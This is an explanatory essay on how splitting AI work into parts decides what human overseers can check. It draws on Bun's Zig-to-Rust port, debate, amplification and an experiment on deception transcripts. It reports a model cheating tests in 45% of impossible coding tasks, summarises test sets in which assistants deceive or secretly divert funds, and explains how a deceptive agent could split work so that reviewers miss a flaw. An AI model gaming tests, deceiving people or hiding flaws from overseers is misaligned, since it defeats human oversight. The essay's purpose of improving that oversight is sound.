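# How task decomposition determines what human overseers can see

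## What overseers see when a task is split up

Task decomposition is the division of a large piece of work into smaller parts, which different people or AI systems do or check separately before someone combines their answers. AI safety researchers study it because AI systems now produce work too long or too technical for one person to check in full, but a person, called the overseer, still has to decide whether to trust it. The overseer may work with AI help. When a task is split up, the overseer reads some of the parts, some of the surrounding context, and some reports on the rest. Whether they can see an error or a deception in what they read depends a good deal on how the task was split.

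In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, creator of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, had Anthropic's AI model Claude translate Bun's source code from the programming language Zig to Rust. About 64 copies of Claude ran at a time over 11 days, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Reading each added line once, at one line a second for eight hours a day, would take 35 days. Sumner instead read the output of the AI workflows for signs of trouble, relied on a test suite with about a million checks, tried the program out and merged the change.

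Other teams have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. An engineer at Google Cloud describes an AI-assisted pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that was too large for any one reviewer to take in. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, and customers reported that reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them closely.

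One kind of mistake in Bun's port from Zig to Rust makes a good test case. Both languages have assertions, which stop a program when a condition is false. In Zig an assertion is an ordinary function, so any code inside its brackets runs in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version that users receive, along with any code inside its brackets. As an invented example, suppose the old program deleted expired login tokens inside such an assertion, in a file that handles sessions. The translated line looks the same, but the released program never deletes the tokens. A second file, which handles requests, accepts any token it finds. Suppose also that a reviewer has one afternoon to check the translation.

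Suppose first that the reviewer splits the work by file. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so 1,448 checkers each get one translated file and report whether it contains an error. The reviewer sees a list of verdicts and opens the files reported to have errors. The assertion in the session file and the lookup in the request file both look normal, so both files may well pass.

The reviewer could also split the review by kind of problem, as Anthropic's *Code Review* does. Several agents examine the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. A further step tests the possible issues against the code's actual behaviour. The product then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining issues by severity, and posts comments on the relevant lines with a summary. The reviewer sees a ranked list. A checker looking for security problems can read both files, so the token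 flaw might appear near the top. If no checker looks for that class of problem, the flaw will be missing from the list, but the list will look just as complete.

A task can also be split by claim. The agent that wrote the port claims that the new program does everything the old one did. That claim breaks into smaller ones, such as that every deletion in the old program also happens in the new one. A second AI system disputes the subclaim it thinks is false, and the two narrow their disagreement to a single line. The reviewer then sees the old line, the new line and a question the Rust manual can answer, and has read almost none of the rest of the million lines.

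### Trees, leaves and rules for combining answers

Strictly, a decomposition is a division of a task or claim into subtasks or subclaims, together with a rule for combining their answers. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Task Decomposition* gives three criteria for a good one: the subtasks should be divisible until they are simple enough, workers should be able to complete each subtask without the others, and the separate answers should combine into an answer to the original task. The split by file does not fully meet the second criterion, because the harm done by the session file depends on what the request file does with old tokens.

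If the subtasks are themselves split, the result is a decomposition tree:

```
Is the port safe to merge?
├── Does the network code behave as before?
│   ├── Does the login code behave as before?
│   │   ├── session file   (leaf)
│   │   └── request file   (leaf)
│   └── ...
└── Does the file-system code behave as before?
    └── ...
```

A leaf is a subtask that is not split further and that a person or system judges directly. If every split in a tree has q parts (the tree's width) and there are d levels of splitting (its depth), the tree has qᵈ leaves. With q = 12 and d = 3, there are 1,728 leaves, enough for every file in Bun. A reviewer who reads only the top-level reports reads 12, each covering about 120 files. A flatter tree with q = 39 and d = 2 also has enough leaves, but the reviewer reads 39 reports, each covering about 37 files.

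The aggregation rule turns the answers to the subtasks into an answer to the whole. Under the rule "all must be true", one bad file is enough to reject the port. Under "a majority must be true", the port could pass with 723 bad files out of 1,448. A majority rule makes more sense when several checkers answer the same question. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls that arrangement "voting", and gives the example of reviewing one piece of code for vulnerabilities with several differently worded prompts. It uses "sectioning" for dividing a task into independent subtasks.

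### Five settings

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many workers can do hard thinking together even if each sees only a small piece of the task. The term also covers the research programme built on that hypothesis. The non-profit Ought set out the idea in a series of talks in spring 2018. Each worker gets a question, a workspace and perhaps 15 minutes. The worker can answer, take notes or ask subquestions, and each subquestion goes to a different worker in a fresh workspace. The worker divides a budget among the subquestions, which limits the size of the tree of questions. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, but they can include pointers to something large, such as a book, that the recipient can open. The workers choose how to split the task, and the person at the top sees the original question and the answers that came back. Ought's *Factored Cognition* presents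 such decompositions as a way to supervise the steps of reasoning directly, whereas other methods supervise only the final result.

Iterated amplification trains an AI by splitting up tasks. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) pair a human H with copies of an AI system X to form a combined system, Amplifyᴴ(X). To answer a question, H asks X k subquestions, one at a time, and then writes the final answer. X learns to predict the combined system's answers, which makes it a better helper in the next round. H chooses how to split the question and sees the k subanswers, plus small parts of any document too long to read. For example, H might divide a comparison of two public transit designs into usefulness, cost and possible risks, each of which can be divided again. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks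 are acceptable, and the researchers hope X learns to make those too.

Two features of the method limit what a person can later inspect. First, to save human time, a model that imitates H splits the tasks for most of the training data, and in the 2018 experiments a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human entirely. Second, the finished X answers in a single step. The tree exists only during training, and X may reach its answers by a quite different route.

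In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues split up the evaluation of work rather than the work itself. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a second model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to score well on the predictions. This fails once the user can no longer tell good work from bad. Leike and colleagues therefore propose recursive reward modelling, a series of agents in which agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate agent Aₖ. If Aₖ writes a fantasy novel, the earlier agent can summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and the user rates the novel using those reports. The user chooses which aspects to assess. Leike and colleagues want that list to be exhaustive, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody rates, and they suggest having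 one agent propose the list while another looks for omissions. As k grows, the user does a smaller share of the checking. Recursive oversight is the general name for arrangements in which AI systems that have themselves been checked help a person check a stronger system or a harder task.

In debate, an AI opponent helps determine how the task is split. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe a game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Each attack on a subclaim selects one branch of the tree, so the judge sees only a single path, which ideally ends at a point simple enough to judge. When the material is too large to read, the debaters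 reveal small parts of it. Irving and colleagues note that this works only if the debaters cannot falsify what they reveal; in their code example, a quoted line must match the file. They also compare debate with amplification, where the subquestions imitate those a human would ask, whereas a debater trying to win may find a question too hard for any human to think of. The judge can learn about the whole tree from one path only to the extent that the debaters find the best attacks. They may fail to do so when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that it is known to contain a flaw but neither side can locate it with feasible effort.

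Agent orchestration came out of product engineering. Anthropic described the pattern in *Building effective agents* and in a code example, *Orchestrator workers* (December 2024). A central language model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into subtasks, gives them to worker models, called subagents, and combines their results. Nobody fixes the subtasks in advance. *MS-Eval* (2026) names the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support this arrangement. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), a specialised prompt and a short list of permitted tools.

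Information can be lost in both directions at a hand-off, where instructions go down to a subagent or its report comes back up. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, a subagent in Claude Code receives only one prompt from the orchestrator, unless it starts as a copy of the whole conversation. Only its final message returns, and the orchestrator may summarise that message again before the person reads it. The model decides when to start subagents and how many, and subagents can start more of their own. Other designs pass on more information. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), each leaf receives the original task, its own objective, descriptions of the relevant tasks above it and summaries of the results it depends on. It sends back a summary, a status of resolved or unresolved, and references to evidence.

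Anthropic's guide lists four benefits of subagents: isolated context, parallel work, specialised instructions and restricted tools. It does not list making the result easier for a person to check, whereas supporting human judgement is the purpose of the four research proposals.

### Accidental gaps and deliberate ones

The agent that did the work may also be the one that divides it for review. When an agent submits an oversized pull request, GitHub advises reviewers to ask the agent to split it into smaller units or summarize each part.

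Suppose the agent splits the task by file. An honest agent might do this because code comes in files, and never notice that the session file and the request file needed to be read together. A deceptive agent knows about the flaw and chooses a split in which no single piece reveals it. It puts the session file in one batch and the request file in another, and leaves the tokens out of both summaries. The reviewer could receive the same batches and summaries in both cases.

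The two cases need different defences. Accidental gaps don't tend to fall where the reviewer isn't looking, so random spot checks find them at the usual rate. If the reviewer reads 50 of the 1,448 files at random, a flaw that is visible in a single file has a 3.5% chance of being in the sample. If the reviewer must read two particular files to see the flaw, the chance of drawing both is (50 × 49) / (1,448 × 1,447), or about 0.12%. An agent that can spread a flaw over two files therefore cuts the reviewer's chance of seeing it by a factor of about thirty, and an agent that can predict which files the reviewer will open can cut that chance to zero.

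If a person splits the task, an AI system can't use the split to deceive overseers, though one that answers the subquestions can still lie. This arrangement may be temporary, because Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable AI system might take over choosing the subquestions too.

### The choices that decide visibility

Whoever makes them, and in whichever setting, these choices determine what the overseer can see:

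- Which questions to ask. Anthropic's Code Review looks by default for bugs that would break a program in use, and passes over formatting preferences and missing tests. A project can also tell it to post no findings at all for certain folders.
- How large to make the pieces: a folder, a file, a function, or whatever one person can deal with in 15 minutes.
- How much context each checker gets. Sumner's AI reviewers saw the changed lines and none of the author's reasoning, so that they would not share the author's interest in getting the code accepted. The agents in Code Review can consult the whole codebase.
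- What the checker reports back. It could be a bare pass or fail, a line number with an explanation, or a list of points still unresolved.
- How to combine the answers. This includes any filter along the way: Code Review drops the candidates that it takes for false alarms before a person sees them.
- Which branch to inspect, and who picks it. The overseer might choose, or draw at random, or follow a ranking by severity, or leave the choice to a debater.
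- What records to keep. A trace is the stored record of an agent run, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a file separate from the main conversation, so a person who wants to know what a subagent did, beyond its final message, has to go and open that file. Ought's design also records what information each worker had at every step, which a reviewer would need in order to tell a checker who missed the token flaw from one who never had the request file.

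## Questions the split leaves out

The overall judgement can be wrong even when every checker answers correctly, because nobody was asked the question that would have exposed the problem. In the invented Bun example, that question is "What deletes expired tokens in the released program?" It doesn't belong to any single file, so no checker is asked it when the work is split by file.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a claim C is true, and splits it into q subclaims under the rule "all must be true". Even with q correct answers, the overseer needs one more claim to reach C, namely that if all q subclaims are true, then C is true. A split is complete when that conditional holds. The conditional can be checked like any other claim, but it seldom appears among the leaves. If it is false, better checkers don't help, and neither do more of them. (A checker with too little context is in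 a different position: the right question is on the list, but the checker can't see enough to answer it.)

### Ten questions about gardening

A recent experiment shows how badly a split can go when an AI system makes it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested ways of combining human and AI judgement on 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that newer models have overtaken. The human raters were laypeople recruited online.

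In one condition, called subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered each one and rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 1. Raters had to answer every subtask that the model rated below 0.8, and could override its answers to the others. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it split a question into 8.86 subtasks and passed 1.77 of them (20%) to raters. Its mean confidence was 0.55 on the subtasks it passed to raters and 0.94 on the rest.

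Three of the test sets consist of transcripts in which an AI assistant is sometimes deceptive and sometimes honest. Raters judged whether the assistant's behaviour in each transcript was suspicious. In Hidden Agenda, the assistant poses as a tutor while trying to get the user to do something unsafe, such as running obscure code. In SHADE-Arena, an agent carries out an ordinary office task and secretly does something harmful at the same time. In Web of Lies, the assistant argues for a false answer to a factual question.

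In one Hidden Agenda transcript, a tutor chatted about gardening while steering the user towards a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the transcript into ten subtasks about gardening, including how to remove weeds, which groundcover to plant and how to keep cats away. In a SHADE-Arena transcript, an agent secretly moved funds to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini split this one into 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment verification, answered them all with high confidence and passed none to a person. All 14 answers could be correct without showing whether the agent had diverted the money.

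The Web of Lies split that Xu and colleagues describe came closer. It included a check of the false claim itself, and people handled two of the subtasks, one on sources and the other on alternative motives. Neither subtask included the question of whether the assistant was being deceptive.

The table shows the number of correct answers on 122 test questions, chosen because GPT-5-mini's confidence on them was low. The human figures are based on majority votes. The last column also covers some questions outside the 122, including some from pilot rounds.

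| Test set | Questions | People alone | GPT-5-mini alone | With delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 48.6% |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 21.2% |
| Hidden Agenda | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4.0% |
| SHADE-Arena | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2.3% |
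| Web of Lies | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 | 20.0% |

On the 17 deception transcripts, delegation produced no correct answers at all. People working alone got 9 of the same 17 right, and GPT-5-mini without any splitting got 14. Seventeen is a small sample, but nine changes from right to wrong and none the other way would happen by chance only about once in 256 experiments. (In their introduction Xu and colleagues give the effect on these sets as "+0pp", which reads like no change. Their appendix makes clear that the zero is the accuracy.)

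A score of zero on a yes-or-no question is strange, since guessing would get about half right. Even a combining step that always answered "not suspicious" would be right about the honest transcripts, which made up about a third of the full pool. Most likely, either all 17 transcripts happened to be deceptive or some of the final answers did not address suspicion at all.

The failure also affected the questions where human judgement could add the most. On the full test of 952 questions, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 85. Deception transcripts made up a third of those 85 (28) but only a fifth of the test. In Hidden Agenda, for example, raters caught assistants trying to get a researcher's email address, which GPT-5-mini missed, though it caught suspicious links that the raters missed. Raters can't use their ability to spot deception when the split gives them only questions about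 gardening.

GPT-5-mini divided the transcripts by topic, as one might divide an ordinary conversation, and the gap was probably an accident. Nothing in the study suggests that the model was trying to protect the deceptive assistants.

### When the subtasks do add up

Outside the deception sets, delegation produced 36 correct answers out of 105, slightly more than the 34 from people alone. Delegation generally helped when the splits were complete and hurt when they left questions out, with some exceptions.

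FACTS Search contains questions such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. That question splits into "When was Pelosi born?" and "Who won the election that year?", and the two answers fully resolve the original. GPT-5-mini passed nearly half of the FACTS subtasks to people, who could look up each fact separately. The score rose from 9 to 11 out of 20, compared with 6 for the model alone. This gain of only two questions is the best evidence in the table for delegation as a way of using people.

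The gain on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long stories, looks larger, from 6 to 10 out of 16. Xu and colleagues say this is because the split focuses attention on the relevant passages. But GPT-5-mini did 99.5% of the subtasks itself, and it scores 10 out of 16 on its own. A simpler explanation is that the model's answers replaced the raters'.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, delegation got 2 of 11 right, while people and the model had each got none. One was about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other was about permeability angles in textiles. Splitting these questions gave the raters something specific to look up. Raters in another condition, who saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, also got 2 right.

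On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the number of correct answers fell by contrast, from 6 out of 12 to 1 with decomposition. The one correct answer was to an organic synthesis problem whose steps follow in order. Answers to the other questions had to satisfy several constraints at once, such as the symmetry of a molecule and the results of a spectroscopic measurement. On some of these questions, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of at least 0.90, sent nothing to the raters and reached a wrong final answer. Xu and colleagues attribute part of this to wrong answers on the leaf subtasks, so a complete list of subtasks would not have been enough. The comparison is also biased in favor of the unassisted raters, because the correct GPQA answer was always the first option. Raters picked the first option 38% of the time on GPQA and 21% of the time on other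 multiple-choice sets.

The overall score barely moved on BIG-Bench, a mixed collection of reasoning problems, but some of its logic puzzles clearly show an incomplete split. GPT-5-mini created subtasks for translating each character's statement into formal logic and gave the translations a confidence of 1.00. It created no subtask for working out which combination of statements could be true, which was the whole difficulty of the puzzle. That work was left to the final combining step, where people had no input.

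The numbers for single test sets are too small to support strong conclusions, and all the results come from one model and one way of splitting. Experts might also do better than lay raters on GPQA. It is also unclear what the raters saw. Xu and colleagues write in their methods section that participants saw the whole split with the model's proposed answers, and their description of the interface agrees, but they write in their results section that participants answered subtasks without viewing the model's answers. If the raters saw those answers, a confident one may have discouraged them from stepping in. If they didn't, they could hardly have corrected the 80% of subtasks that the model kept.

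### What people miss on a shortened list

Raters had only the subtasks to answer, but the interface displayed the original question beside them. A rater given ten gardening questions could therefore have noticed that the answers would not settle whether the tutor was suspicious. In the 1970s, psychologists used fault trees to study whether people notice this kind of gap.

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into categories, and those into narrower ones. Risk analysts use fault trees for hazards too new or too rare to have a track record, such as leaks from buried nuclear waste. Someone has to decide which branches to draw. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted 2012) reports an experiment on how missing branches affect people's judgement, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the task and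 the results.

The tree in the experiment showed reasons a car might fail to start. Students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many were due to each cause. One group saw six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) plus a category for all other problems. A second group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition system and mischief branches. A third group's tree kept those three but left out the battery, fuel system and other engine problems. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

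A person who noticed the missing branches would add those branches' share to "all other problems". The second group's figure for "all other problems" should therefore equal the total that the first group, which saw the full tree, gave to the starting system, ignition, mischief and "other".

| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | What it should have become | What it became |
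|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students assigned most of the missing share to the causes still listed. With three branches removed, their estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43%, and for the fuel system from 19% to 31%. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a starting failure was less likely overall. If the same holds for code review, a reviewer with a short list of possible failures will misjudge where the risk lies and may also underestimate the total risk.

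On the same pruned tree, the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while the students moved about 16%. As far as groups this small can show, expertise seems to have helped somewhat more than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. The mechanics still gave the unlisted causes less than half their proper share.

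Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such results. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

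P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

When someone unpacks H into specific parts, the parts together usually have more support than the summary phrase, because each part brings its own examples to mind. People tend to give "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" a higher probability than "death in an accident". Unpacking A lowers the judged probability of H for the same reason.

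The car data allow a rough estimate of how much support an event loses when its description is reduced to a vague phrase. On the full tree, the students gave 46.8% to "other" and the three causes missing from the first pruned tree, and 53.3% to the battery, fuel and engine, a ratio of 0.88. On the pruned tree, they gave 14.0% to "other" and 85.7% to the same three named causes, a ratio of 0.16. If the support for the named causes stayed the same, packing everything else into "all other problems" cut its support by a factor of about 5.4. The factor is 5.3 for the second pruned tree and 2.9 for the mechanics.

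Researchers disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees?*, designed an experiment to separate three explanations. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may take their cue from how credible the tree seems. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested another explanation, that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, estimates leaned towards equal shares. The lean was weaker in people who knew the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. Fox and Clemen concluded that the earlier explanations could not fully account for the effect.

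A pull towards equal shares probably doesn't fully explain the car experiment either. Someone who knew nothing about cars would give each of the seven categories on the full tree a seventh, so "other" and the three causes missing from the pruned tree would together get 57%. On the pruned tree, which has four categories, "other" would get 25%, a fall of 32 points. The students' estimates fell by 33 and 38 points even though they clearly had opinions about cars, so something else must have added to the effect. Equal shares could explain the 23-point fall in the mechanics' estimate.

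*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, again found that the way a question divides up the possibilities affects the answer. But the effect depended more on context than the replicators had expected.

The dispute affects how reviews should be designed. If the problem is that people don't think of what is missing, a reminder should fix most of it. If they start by giving every category an equal share of the risk, the number of categories will affect their judgement even when they remember everything. Six headings for formatting problems and one for security would then make security look like a seventh of the risk.

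### Getting the missing question onto the list

One remedy is to make the overall objective its own subtask. Xu and colleagues propose a version of this in which a classifier would identify items that concern deception, and the prompt would then require subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as whether its behaviour in each section fits its stated goal. They also suggest always including the step that determines the final answer, which would have helped with the logic puzzles. For deception transcripts, they also suggest leaving the text whole and having an AI highlight the suspicious passages. They have not tested any of these ideas.

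The other conditions in the experiment provide some indirect evidence, because raters in those conditions answered the suspicion question directly. On the 17 deception transcripts, people alone got 9 right, and people who also saw the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, got 13. Both results are far better than zero, so restoring the question would very likely recover a good part of the loss. But nobody has shown that a split with the question restored would beat the undivided transcript.

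The question about the overall objective would also have to go to a person, whatever the model's confidence. The experiment's rule required people to answer only the subtasks on which GPT-5-mini's reported confidence was low. On the deception sets, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only about half the time, so confidence was useless as a guide.

Size is the harder problem. A rater can read a whole transcript, but "Is the port safe to merge?" was too big a task for Bun's reviewer. The reviewer would have to split it again, this time into questions about behaviour that crosses files, such as which code creates, checks and deletes a login token. The new list could also have gaps, but it would include questions that a split by file leaves out.

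A second, independent split is useful if the two splits have different gaps. The two pruned car trees are an ideal case, because together they name all six causes. The overseer would need to merge the lists before anyone starts estimating. If each group works from its own tree and only the estimates are combined, each group will already have underrated the causes missing from its tree.

Two splits may well omit the same question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model omits the decisive question in 30% of tasks. If a second split omitted it independently at the same rate, both would miss it in 9% of tasks. If the second split omitted it in 80% of the cases where the first did, both would miss it in 24%. Running GPT-5-mini twice with the same prompt would probably be closer to the second case, since it missed the suspicion question in all three deception sets. A different model, a different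 prompt or a person who hasn't seen the first list should do better. Leike and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, a second agent that looks for omissions. Neither the fault-tree studies nor Xu and colleagues' experiment tested a second split.

The overseer can also ask outright whether anything is missing. This is the only one of the three remedies that has been tested directly, and its weakest form did poorly. The car trees had a category for all other problems and a warning that the list was probably incomplete, yet people moved only 16% to 41% of the missing share into that category. The wording of the question was already favourable, because the students were estimating how many trips out of 100, and Tversky and Koehler found that judgements are distorted less when people estimate frequencies than probabilities.

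It would be better to ask people to name specific things that could be missing before they judge how much the list covers. The unpacking effect implies that they will then take the gap more seriously, and an experiment with 32 experienced search planners supports this. Planners who first considered five ways a lost person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. Higher estimates are not always more accurate, because unpacking inflates the estimate for whatever a person spells out. For an overseer, the main benefit is the list of possible omissions, since each one can become a new subtask.

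How well this works depends on what the person knows. Anyone who knew the aim was to detect deception could see what was missing from ten gardening questions. But to ask about the expired tokens, a reviewer would have to know how Rust treats code inside assertions, or at least think to ask what happens to old tokens.

A dishonest agent could exploit the same psychology. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of the car tree into two made that cause seem more important. The agent could describe a dozen harmless risks in detail and leave the real one under "miscellaneous". Before reading the agent's list, overseers can partly protect themselves by writing down what they would want to check.

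## How small the pieces should be, and when to stop splitting

Even if the list of questions has no gaps, the overseer has to decide how finely to divide the work. Smaller pieces are easier to judge, but there are more of them, and more of the possible errors involve several pieces at once, so no single checker sees the whole error.

A flaw in Bun's port, for example, might involve one line that frees some memory and another, 70 lines later, that still uses it. If someone cuts the code into pieces of m lines without looking at the content, the two lines end up in different pieces with probability 70/m, or with certainty if m is 70 or less. The reading times assume one line a second, as before.

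| Lines per piece | Reading time per piece | Pieces | Pairs of pieces | Chance that a cut separates the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 697 (the average file) | 12 minutes | 1,448 | 1 million | 10% |
| 140 | 2 minutes | 7,209 | 26 million | 50% |
| 70 | 1 minute | 14,418 | 104 million | 100% |

These figures overstate the problem, because most pairs of pieces are unrelated and a sensible reviewer would keep together functions that call each other. Even so, cutting the reading time to a tenth multiplies the number of pairs by about a hundred.

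### Splitting until a check exists

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a stopping rule called contract-first decomposition. An agent may delegate a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result, and it chooses that check before the work begins. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the agent splits the task and applies the same rule to each part. It stops splitting when every part has a check that somebody can carry out, such as a formal proof or a unit test (a short program that checks whether one part of the code gives the expected result).

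In Bun's case, "port the session code" has no precise check, but anyone can check "port the function that reads a token's expiry date" by running the old and new functions on the same ten thousand tokens and comparing the answers.

Under this rule, the size of a piece depends on what people and machines can verify, whereas in Ought's design it depends on what a worker can do in about 15 minutes. A task with a strong check can stay large. If an agent sorts a billion records, nobody needs to divide the job to check it, because a simple program can confirm that the output is in order and contains the same records as the input.

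Pieces can also be too small to be worth delegating. The delegating agent has to negotiate, write the contract and verify the result, all of which take computation. Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe a "complexity floor". If a task is short, predictable and of little consequence, this overhead can exceed its value, and the agent should do the task itself.

The rule is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) draws on it in a plan for evaluating agent platforms, but has no results yet.

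Its weak point is the task at the top. The agent splits that task because nobody can verify it whole, so checks on the parts have to replace a check on the whole, which works only if the split is complete. In the invented token example, every translated function could pass its own test while the released program never deleted a token. The overseer would also need a contract for how the parts fit together, such as a test that logs in, waits for the token to expire and then tries to use it.

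An agent may also find a way to pass a test without doing the work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. That model dates from April 2026, and newer ones have overtaken it.

### Parts that stay matters of judgement

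Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also raise the deeper problem that, in contract-first decomposition, an agent may keep splitting a task without ever reaching parts that anyone can verify.

They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

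Their main example is a safety assessment that estimates the probability that a new AI system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely put the system where it could do serious harm and see what happens. Instead, they collect indirect evidence, some of it from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them. One subtask of the assessment is to decide how relevant an experiment on a particular model organism is to the new system.

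Suppose an agent applies the contract-first rule to that subtask. It can split off checkable questions about whether the experiment ran as its report describes, whether the result holds up on a second run, and how the two models differ in size and training. The hard question, how much those differences matter, would remain. Further splitting would produce more checkable facts without answering it.

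According to Bowkis and colleagues, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all assume that a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each subtask. They expect experts to keep disagreeing on some subtasks. (Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, helped to propose debate in 2018.)

For subjective tasks, such as designing a compelling logo, Tomašev and colleagues would have a person state preferences and give feedback over several rounds. This suits matters of taste, but the question of whether an experiment is relevant has a right answer, and an expert who gets it wrong may never find out.

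Tasks that look well defined can contain such judgements too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system searches for ways to make another misbehave. The agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the other system did and how to present the results. A contract to "run 10,000 attacks and report the success rate" has a precise check, but the check covers none of those choices.

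This points to a risk in contract-first decomposition that its inventors don't discuss where they introduce the rule. An agent that may hand over only verifiable tasks has a reason to replace a hard question with a related, easier one. For example, "Is the system honest?" becomes "Did the system pass the honesty test?", which has a precise check. Every leaf can then be correct even though the tree no longer includes the judgement about what the test shows.

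Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the main task, but they leave open how often that is true in AI safety research. Their condition is a better stopping rule than verifiability alone. The overseer should keep splitting while the parts get easier to judge, and stop when a split only moves the difficulty elsewhere. If a part is still hard to judge at that point, the overseer should ask several experts to answer separately and report any disagreement, rather than force the part into a pass or a fail. Bowkis and colleagues mention structured methods for this, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the others' estimates and revise their own. They doubt that such methods will be enough.

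They also suggest the opposite approach of using fewer, larger pieces. An agent would condense a large body of research into a handful of new studies, and a second agent would try to predict the original research's conclusions from those studies alone. The condensed version would be judged by how accurate the predictions were. People could then read a few complete studies instead of fragments of many. Nobody has tried this yet, and a condensed version could score well even if the original conclusions were wrong.

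### Two experiments with programmers

Researchers can measure whether splitting makes work easier to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did so in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* by giving people faulty programs to repair. GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, had written the programs as answers to 30 competition problems. The 30 participants were 11 experts, including six medallists from national or international olympiads, and 19 people who could solve medium problems but seldom hard ones. Together they worked for 177 hours.

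Wen and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to learn how to divide a program so that people could repair it more easily, and for that they needed a measure of how much a division helps. They call it assistive value:

η(A) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here A is the program after GPT-4 has divided it into functions, Aₜ is the program after a person has worked on it for time t, eval is the share of test cases the program passes, and T is the time limit. The measure is the area under the curve of quality against time, so it rewards both a better final program and a faster repair. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at the start and the time limit is an hour. If one division lets a person fix the program completely after 30 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 30 + 1 × 30 = 42. If another lets the person fix it after 10 minutes, the value is 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 54. Wen and colleagues also checked that each divided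 program gave the same outputs on the test cases as the original, so that a high score could not come from GPT-4 fixing the fault itself.

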